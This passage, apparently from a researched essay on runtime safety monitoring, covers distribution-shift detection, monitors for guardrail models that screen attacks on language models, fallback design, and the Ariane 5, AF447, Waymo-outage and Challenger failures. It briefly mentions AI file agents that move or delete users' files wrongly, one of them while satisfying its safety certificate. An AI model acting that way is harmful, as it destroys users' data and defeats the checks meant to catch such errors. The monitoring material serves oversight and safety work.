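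A deadline would solve this for the arbiter. Suppose the specification assumes that the bus is active in at least one of every 50 steps. An arbiter that alternates turns between the two masters can guarantee each of them access within 100 steps. A lock lasting 50 steps proves the assumption false, so a simple counter can trigger an alarm. The guarantee also degrades gracefully. If the bus is active only once in every 80 steps, each master still gets access within 160.

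## Detecting that an assumption has failed

A counter can detect a long bus lock because the lock is visible at every step. Most assumptions behind a guarantee for a learned system are harder to check, because they concern things nobody observes directly, such as the mix of future cases or the true distance to an obstacle. To find out when one fails, designers have to build a detector, and detectors miss some failures and raise some false alarms.

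### Checking assumptions by name

Designers can start from the written list of assumptions. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a monitor for each assumption behind a proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled, that its distance measurements are accurate to within a known error, and that its sonar neither misses obstacles nor reports false ones. A strong current or murky water could make these assumptions false.

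Because the vehicle must estimate its distance to an obstacle, a monitor can give only a probability that its assumption holds. Another component combines these probabilities into a lower limit on the chance that the mission is safe. It is a lower limit because a failed assumption does not always lead to harm.

Murky water can break several assumptions at once, so it would be wrong to multiply the probabilities that each one holds. Suppose five assumptions each hold with probability 98%. The probability that all five hold is 90% if no two ever fail together, and 98% if they always fail together. A designer who doesn't know how the failures are related can rely only on the 90%.

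The monitor should also leave out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. It needs to check for missed obstacles only while the sonar reports none, and for false reports only once the sonar reports an obstacle. The paper explains this correctly, but its printed formula swaps the two conditions, so a monitor built from the formula would check for missed obstacles only when the sonar had already reported one. The paper includes no tests of the design.

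An assumption about dynamics is often easier to check because a system can compare its model's prediction with what happens next. Fisac and colleagues' drone did this when it flew into the fan's airflow, and it needed no human to label the data. Software agents can do the same. If Gemini CLI had checked that the new folder existed, it would have discovered that the command had failed before moving any files. This kind of check works only if the first mismatch does no serious damage.

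### Failing Loudly

An assumption about the distribution of data requires a different test, because one case gives almost no information about a distribution. A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of these tests, introduced the phrase in its title to machine learning. It pointed out that ordinary software often raises an error on unexpected input, while learned systems tend to fail silently.

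They used two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. They altered these in ten ways, which included adding noise, rotating images, making changes designed to fool a classifier, and removing images from one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

Testing every pixel works poorly, so the researchers compared several ways of reducing an image to a few numbers. The best method used the output of an ordinary image classifier, which gives a probability for each of the ten classes. The test measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new values of each probability. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, each of the ten comparisons had a false-alarm limit of 0.5%. Another method trained a new classifier to tell old images from new ones, and raised an alarm if that classifier did better than chance.

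The table shows how often the tests detected a shift:

| Method and shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old-or-new classifier, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Class probabilities, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Class probabilities, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Class probabilities, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

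With 100 images, even the best method missed more than half of the shifts. A standard formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test explains why. When the test compares 100 new images with 10,000 old ones at the 0.5% significance level, it raises an alarm only if the measured distance exceeds about 0.17. With 10,000 new images, that threshold falls to about 0.025. A shift of 0.1 can raise a certified risk from 5% to 15%, but a test on 100 tasks would usually miss it.

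The tests also detected harmless shifts. The sixes in MNIST's training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its test set, and the best tests detected this shift, although classifiers handle it easily. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by having a person label the images that look most typical of the new data, then measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

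### Monitoring a stream

Repeating a batch test every day produces too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within 14 days. Making each test stricter solves this but makes real shifts harder to detect.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) test for a rise in the error rate, to avoid alarms over harmless shifts. They compute an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average error rate since, using confidence bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the data drift.

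In one experiment, a classifier labeled altered images of digits, with the tolerance set at 10%. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. The method can also monitor how often a set of predicted labels omits the correct one, so it can check a conformal guarantee directly.

An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly, though. Suppose the file agent deletes the wrong files in 5% of tasks, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. After 1,000 tasks the office reorganises its folders, and the rate rises to 14%. The average does not reach 10% for another 1,250 tasks, and the lower bound takes longer still. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm to 5%.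 Instead, if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, it guarantees that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

The method also requires identifying which outcomes were really errors, which can be expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a few human labels with many from a second model. Suppose the second model flags 12% of unchecked answers as errors. On the answers that people have checked, it flags 9%, but the true error rate is 11%. The method adds the missing 2 points and estimates an error rate of 14%. This correction removes the second model's bias on average, so a poor model delays the alarm but doesn't invalidate the limit on false alarms.

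In one test, a language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. Each step provided one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. The average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until about step 500, after the model had handled about 3,500 more questions. Using the checked answers alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With the best labelling model, it came at about step 450. This kind of monitor suits harms that an operator can tolerate for a while, but it is too slow to prevent a single irreversible harm.

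### Scoring a single input

A detector has to score each input separately to stop a single dangerous action. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from their training averages, relative to how much those features normally vary. Suppose a network computes two uncorrelated features, one with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the other with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. An input with features 14 and 6 has a squared distance of (4/2)² + (1/0.5)² = 8. The full formula also accounts for correlations between features.

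Another score comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. But they can all make the same mistake, just as the varied simulators behind SPiDR could all omit the same effect. In one case, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty stayed low on a slippery road.

Both scores depend only on the input. If a robot's brakes wear down, its inputs may look the same as before while its stopping distance increases. Only a comparison with real stopping distances would then reveal the problem.

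There are also mathematical limits on what a detector can learn. Designers rarely have examples of every unusual input, so detectors often have to learn from ordinary data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, proves that no such detector can work for all distributions. One reason is that ordinary and unusual inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain folder layout is equally common in ordinary tasks and in tasks outside the assumptions. A detector should accept this layout if outside tasks are rare and flag it if they are common, but ordinary data don't show how common outside tasks are.

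*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even without the overlap and with no fixed limit on the amount of training data. Detection becomes possible if every outside input is more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an outside input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

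However, nobody can confirm τ from ordinary data, so this detector relies on an assumption about inputs its designers have never seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their work, advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere, but finds that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style.

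### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day, and 10 of them lie outside the assumptions. The detector catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are real. Staff who repeatedly investigate alarms and find nothing wrong may stop taking them seriously.

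For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.09% of ordinary tasks. Another option is to raise an alarm only when a second detector agrees. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the two together give about 8 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day. Two detectors that use the same features will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

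The daily total can be useful even if individual alarms are not. If the number of outside tasks rises from 10 to 60, the total rises from about 109 alarms to 153. Only about a third of those 153 are real, but chance typically moves the total by about 10, so an increase of about 44 is strong evidence of a shift.

Detectors can look better in published tests than they would in use, because failures are often much more common in test data. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content and attacks on a language model. Privacy rules can prevent staff from reading users' requests, so they cannot check the guardrail's decisions themselves. The researchers used another model, the evaluator, to predict whether each decision was correct. They tested it on 13 datasets, each time preparing it on 12 and testing it on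 the one left out. The table gives the most accurate evaluator for each guardrail:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy | Guardrail errors caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 62% | 74% |

An evaluator that always trusted the guardrail would be right only as often as the guardrail itself. These evaluators were right more often, so they clearly detected errors on unfamiliar data. But the guardrails were wrong in 31% to 42% of cases. If a guardrail made only one error in every 1,000 decisions, most of the alarms from a similar evaluator would be false.

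The evaluators in the table gave only yes-or-no answers. Others gave a probability that the guardrail was right, but even the best one's stated confidence differed from the real accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Their rankings of the decisions were more useful. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could accept the top 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10% and check the rest more closely. But choosing the cutoff requires labelled data, and a cutoff that works on the test datasets may not work on a service's own traffic.

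### Safety performance indicators

An alarm is easier to interpret if designers have decided in advance which part of the safety argument it concerns. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, provides a way to do this. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard takes a claim-based approach to the safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each claim. A safety performance indicator links one of these claims to a measured value and a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim and any conclusion that depends on it are in doubt.

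For the warehouse robot, one claim might be that at most 10% of stops fall outside the predicted interval. The indicator could be the share of misses in the last 1,000 stops, with a threshold of 12%. If the true rate is 10%, chance typically moves this share by about one percentage point, so a share above 12% is worth investigating. Most misses don't cause a collision, so the indicator can reveal a problem before an accident.

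Deliveries per hour would not be a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. The same is true of a file agent's success rate, which stayed high with Baheri and Wei's plug-in filter in place. Safety performance indicators, like monitors for named assumptions, cover only what someone has thought to write down.

### A gradual response

A distance score can trigger an alarm when it crosses a threshold, but it can also change a system's behaviour gradually. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) converts the Mahalanobis distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1. It then mixes the trained model's prediction with a fallback prediction, giving the model the trust weight and the fallback the remainder. By default, the fallback for a numerical prediction ignores the input and uses the mean and spread of the model's predictions on its training data. The trust weight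 never rises as the distance grows, and it approaches zero for extremely unusual inputs.

Suppose the robot's model predicts a stopping distance of 150 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, while the fallback is 200 cm with a standard deviation of 60 cm. TrustMix's formulas give:

| Trust in the model | Predicted distance | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
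| 1 | 150 cm | 10 cm | 170 cm |
| 0.9 | 155 cm | 26 cm | 207 cm |
| 0.5 | 175 cm | 50 cm | 274 cm |
| 0 | 200 cm | 60 cm | 320 cm |

A robot that keeps the clearance in the last column becomes more cautious as its surroundings become less familiar. The clearance grows quickly at first because the mixture includes both the fallback's wider spread and the gap between the two predictions.

TrustMix uses ordinary data held out from training to learn how quickly to reduce trust as inputs get farther from the training data. The model tends to do worse on the more distant inputs, but this pattern was much stronger in some tasks than in others. The rank correlation between distance and error, which would be 1 if they always rose together, was 0.49 for face photographs but only 0.08 for the engine power of a ship.

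Ziomek and colleagues scored numerical predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the true value. On corrupted face photographs, TrustMix scored 1.57, compared with 8.36 for the original model and 2.12 for a simpler method that used the same distance to widen the model's uncertainty. On weather data from new places and seasons, TrustMix scored 0.24, compared with 1.64 for the original model. On reviews from other websites, it did about as well as the simpler method.

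For image classification, TrustMix's main benefit was better calibration. On heavily corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 29 percentage points to 19. TrustMix did not consistently give the correct label a higher probability than other methods did.

These predictions degrade gracefully but have no safety guarantee. Trust always falls as the distance grows, but the fallback may still be wrong. If the robot needs 400 cm to stop on an unfamiliar floor, a clearance of 320 cm will not prevent a collision.

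A gradual response makes false alarms less disruptive. In the service with 10,000 tasks a day, the 100 wrongly flagged tasks could continue with a little more caution instead of stopping. This works for quantities that a system can adjust by degrees, such as speed and clearance, but not for all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a folder. A gradual response can also hide a problem, because a robot may come to rely mostly on its fallback without anyone noticing. The operator can prevent this by recording the trust weight and setting an alarm for when its average falls too low.

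## What happens after the alarm

A robot that slows down on an unfamiliar floor can respond without help, but most alarms require someone or something else to act. The designer of such an alarm assumes that the receiver will understand it, that there will be time to act, and that the system can reach a safe state. These assumptions can fail even when the system correctly detects that something is wrong, as happened in the loss of a rocket, the crash of an airliner and a traffic jam of driverless taxis.

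### A diagnostic message read as flight data

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Two identical units measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. The main computer was supposed to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The units' software converted this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number had always stayed small enough. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number overflowed. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they wrongly believed it could not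 get too large.

When the active unit detected the error, it reported the failure, stored the details and shut down its processor, as specified. The standby unit had done the same a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software on the same flight, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer interpreted a diagnostic bit pattern from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

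The alarm was prompt, but the main computer's only planned response was to switch units. The Board blames a design culture that considered only random hardware faults. Suppose each unit breaks down at random on one flight in 1,000. Both then break down on only one flight in a million, so it is reasonable to shut down a unit at the first sign of trouble. But a software error affects both units at once, so the second unit gives no protection.

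The error occurred in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for the first 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown. The error shut down two units that the Board describes as "still healthy". Ruchkin and colleagues' advice to monitor only the assumptions that matter at the moment would have applied here.

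The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate. This makes sense for a rocket, which cannot stop in mid-air and needs some idea of where it is pointing. As a general rule it is riskier, because a receiver that cannot tell a rough estimate from a good one may rely too much on the rough one, and the failure then becomes silent. The Board also recommended considering whether to confine an error to the task in which it occurs, which avoids this problem. With the error confined, only the alignment routine would have stopped, and the main computer would have continued to receive good data.

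### Less than a minute to respond

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, describes what happened.

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes so steep that the wings lose lift. In normal operation, the A330's computers keep the pilots from raising the angle that far. On this flight, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system then reacted as designed. It rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to control rules with fewer protections.

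The aircraft remained flyable. Its computers still limited the load on the structure and would have kept it nearly level if the pilots had given no nose-up or nose-down commands. Control of the aircraft degraded gracefully, but the guarantee against stalling no longer held.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | A pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
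| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree again |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain has just returned from his rest, and the stall warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilots quickly noticed the loss of airspeed readings, and one of them read out the change in control rules. But neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which specifies a pitch and thrust to hold. The cockpit screen listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of protections, but not the fault itself. Meanwhile, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and it left its safe flight envelope in less than a minute.

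An alarm is in time only if people can notice it, understand it and act before the harm occurs. The safety model relied on the crew diagnosing the problem quickly and reacting to the stall warning within a few seconds. But the copilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. In simulators, they had met stall warnings at low altitude, when they were expecting them. On the night of the accident, another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the BEA thinks the crew may never have recognised the warning.

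The stall warning also stopped when the danger was greatest. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and gave no warning, although the real angle was above 40 degrees. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. A monitor that can lose its input therefore needs a separate signal for "unable to tell", so that people do not mistake silence for safety.

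Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities concluded that the procedure for this failure kept the risk under control. The BEA found, however, that crews had repeatedly failed to apply it, so their safe flights were not evidence that it worked. Some had also dismissed brief stall warnings as false. The BEA thinks other pilots would probably ignore such a warning too, so it is hard to attribute the accident only to an unusually weak crew.

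### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

The pilots had to respond within seconds because an aircraft cannot stop and wait for advice. Waymo's driverless taxis do stop and wait when it is unclear how to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a remote worker then advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reported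 that a Waymo director later told city supervisors the cars had handled the outage well at first. By evening, requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and cars were stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, waiting for replies.

Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases, or about 4%, so most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves. But even a temporary stop can do harm. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026), the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

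The city could not easily get the cars moved either. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

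Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars can cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. It also introduced a system for prioritising problems and gave its hotline staff more training. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents but would not say how many staff it had added. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

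The software change reduces requests by removing a human check, so safety at dark intersections now depends more on the cars' own decisions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many involved a confirmation. The change also applies only to power cuts. In November 2026, several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

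### When stopping endangers others

Koopman and Widen (2024) warned in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that stops to avoid a crash can increase the risk to other people. By then, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, although nobody had definitively shown that the interference harmed anyone. Groups of robotaxis had also become stranded, in one case reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights.

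Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of safety make this problem easy to miss. One major car safety standard defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to people caused by a malfunction. A car that stops as designed has not malfunctioned or hit anyone, so it could satisfy a guarantee about crashes while blocking an ambulance. Similarly, Baheri and Wei's agent could satisfy its certificate while deleting someone's photographs.

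One proposal is to count harmful effects on the rest of society as losses, and to require designers to meet constraints as well as reduce overall risk. For example, a robotaxi might have to avoid any street where another is already stuck. This constraint is practical because the designer doesn't need to estimate how much an extra stopped car would delay every possible emergency vehicle.

But a car that keeps moving to clear the road can be dangerous too. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over would have been the right response to a dark traffic light, but here staying still was safest.

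When a self-driving car cannot continue its trip, it comes to rest in a state engineers call a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard. Under that standard, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, might no longer qualify.

### Many alarms at once

A support team that copes easily on ordinary days can be overwhelmed when many systems need help for the same reason. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs help about once every ten hours, for a total of 100 requests an hour. If each request takes two minutes to answer, five operators can handle 150 an hour. As long as the requests are independent of each other, the average wait is less than half a minute, according to a standard queueing formula.

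Then the power fails in one district, and 300 cars ask for help within ten minutes. Ignoring requests from the rest of the fleet, the approximate waits are:

| Operators | Cars that ask | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 55 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 | 30 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

Doubling the staff still leaves cars standing in the road for most of an hour. Answering every request at once would take twelve times the usual number of operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cutting requests by 90% works almost as well, and Waymo took this approach with its message to the fleet. But this only helps if the company has foreseen the cause and the cars can safely manage without advice.

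The real delays could be longer than those in the table. Smith points out that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral, and that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. If the first car in a line is the last to get an answer, the cars behind it cannot move even after they get theirs. Smith adds that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

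The staffing plan in this example has the same weakness as the backup unit on Ariane 5. Both rely on failures being independent, so both stop working when one cause affects everything at once.

### What a working fallback needs

A fallback needs an explicit safe state, including the conditions under which it is safe and the people it protects. For a robotaxi, this could be a parking space outside the traffic lanes, unless someone might be under the car. For the A330, it was a steady pitch and thrust, since an aircraft has to keep flying. Baheri and Wei assume that their file agent can always halt safely, but a machine in motion may not be able to.

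Designers also have to limit how many systems may fall back at once. If five operators need two minutes per request and no car should wait longer than five minutes, they can handle at most 15 simultaneous requests. The company has to keep the number of cars likely to need help at the same moment to 15 or fewer. It can do this by programming the cars to handle the most likely shared problems without help, by limiting how many operate in one area, or by taking them off the road before a storm. When equipment is duplicated, as with Ariane's two units, engineers can use different software in each so that one error is less likely to disable both.

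The company must have enough people available to respond to the largest shared failure it is prepared to handle. They also need to have practised the response without knowing in advance what would go wrong. If everyone in a drill expects the alarm, the company will underestimate how long people take to respond, and this estimate determines whether a warning counts as timely.

Finally, a fallback needs a rule for resuming normal operation. The A330's flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. It came back automatically several times, sometimes in a different mode, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot switched it on again. The BEA questions the flight director's automatic return because it can make the guidance seem reliable again.

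A rule for resuming should therefore specify what evidence shows that the failed assumption holds again, and who must confirm it. A fleet should also restart gradually, since 300 cars sent back to the same dark intersections could fill the queue again within minutes. But the conditions for resuming must be achievable, or a robot that classifies every situation as unfamiliar will never leave its fallback.

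## The arguments for each design

A fallback makes sense only if the guarantee stops holding at some point. The designer can fix that point in advance or let the guarantee weaken as far as the mathematics supports. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger after engineers and managers had let a guarantee weaken without any proof to support it.

### Erosion treated as a safety margin

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing everyone on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary one. NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Thiokol, originally expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how they gave up that assumption step by step:

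| Flight | What happened to the O-rings | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring lost 0.053 inches to hot gas | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings in both boosters | Accepted the risk |
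| April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it six times in a row |
| January 1986 | The joints were at 31°F | Launched Challenger |

An analysis predicted that the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters could erode by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still held the pressure, and the difference became the "safety margin" used to justify further flights. But the prediction applied only if the primary ring sealed. When one failed to seal in April 1985, it eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum.

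The physicist Richard Feynman attacked a similar claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report. Officials had noted that erosion on an earlier flight reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the rings to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design allowed for no cracks. The erosion model was itself only a curve fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve, so erosion predicted at 0.090 inches could reach 0.180 from that scatter alone.

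Nobody had proved a function B(*d*) for the joint, so it never had a guarantee that degrades gracefully in the strict sense. NASA was measuring the damage rather than how wrong its assumptions were. Temperature would have been better to watch. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring kept contact with the moving metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

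### The argument for failing loudly

1. People who oversee a system act more reliably on a clear statement than on a slowly worsening number.
2. If a promise weakens a little at a time, people come to accept each new level as normal.
3. Outside the range in which anyone has tested its assumptions, a bound is an extrapolation.
4. Designers should therefore withdraw the guarantee at an edge that they have stated in advance.

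The wording of a limit affects both what it rules out and who has to produce evidence. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, writes that "a no-go below 53°F" turned into "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness" at NASA. The first version rules out a launch at 31°F, while the second leaves managers to decide how cold is too cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers who warned about the cold did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. Under a fixed limit, managers would have needed data showing that it was safe.

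However, NASA did have a clear statement, in the form of a launch constraint, and it didn't stop any flights. The manager who imposed the constraint also waived it before each flight, and his superiors apparently didn't know that it existed. The Commission saw the waivers as a breakdown of the safety system. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) disagrees with the Commission's reading of the rules. She explains that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review rather than a halt, and that a waiver was a signed document showing that the review had taken place.

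If Vaughan is right, a clear statement helps only when it has a definite consequence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down, for each monitored assumption, the signal and threshold that show it has failed, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the matter. The person with that authority should not also be responsible for keeping launches on schedule.

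Vaughan's research gives stronger support to the second premise. She coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to treat departures from expected performance as acceptable. When NASA first accepted damage to the O-rings, it made the amount of damage a numerical standard, and each safe return became a precedent for accepting that much again. Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The aviation authority counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure and certified an engine for half the time that test engines had survived. NASA ended up certifying blades for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, a point at which inspectors had already found cracks. Software may be heading the same way. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worries that people will not take prompt injection seriously until an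 attack causes real economic harm.

People can also learn to ignore alarms. After Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies, tracking trends and including astronauts in the final launch review. It still lost the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, after getting used to foam breaking off and striking the vehicle. In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces both accidents to frequent warnings that came to look routine.

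Stating where a guarantee ends cannot prevent normalization, but it means that somebody has to decide to move the limit, which leaves a record. A bound that degrades gracefully can rise from 5% to 15% without anyone making a decision. The record also has to reach the people in charge. NASA's lowest-level reviews involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, which had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top-level review. Those two pages should have included the original limit and the number of times that flights had exceeded it, because a comparison with the previous flight will nearly always look reassuring.

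The third premise fits Challenger well, since the launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it. But a defender of graceful bounds can fairly object that the limit δ/α on how far a robot crosses its line comes from a proof covering a push of any size, not from a curve fitted to data. Even so, that limit stops holding once the push is faster than the robot can retreat. The guarantee should therefore end where engineers have stopped checking the proof's conditions, even if the formula still gives a value beyond that point.

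The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary, but even one set at 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, would have kept Challenger on the ground. That limit would have been a poor choice, because all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Managers missed this pattern the night before the launch because they compared only the flights with damage.

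A more serious objection is that withdrawing a guarantee discards what engineers know about conditions just outside its assumptions. An operator who cannot stop immediately still needs to know how dangerous the situation is.

### The argument for degrading gracefully

1. Every assumption about the real world is slightly false, so a guarantee that needs exact truth is always void.
2. Detectors miss small errors, so systems will often run on false assumptions without any alarm.
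3. Stopping has costs, which makes it a poor response to a small error.
4. A number lets people rank risks and deal with the largest first.
5. Designers should therefore prove how much of the guarantee survives an error of a given size.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that testing whether a model learned from data exactly matches the system is uninformative. A finite sample almost never gives exactly the right probabilities, so we already know that the monitor ought to raise an alarm.

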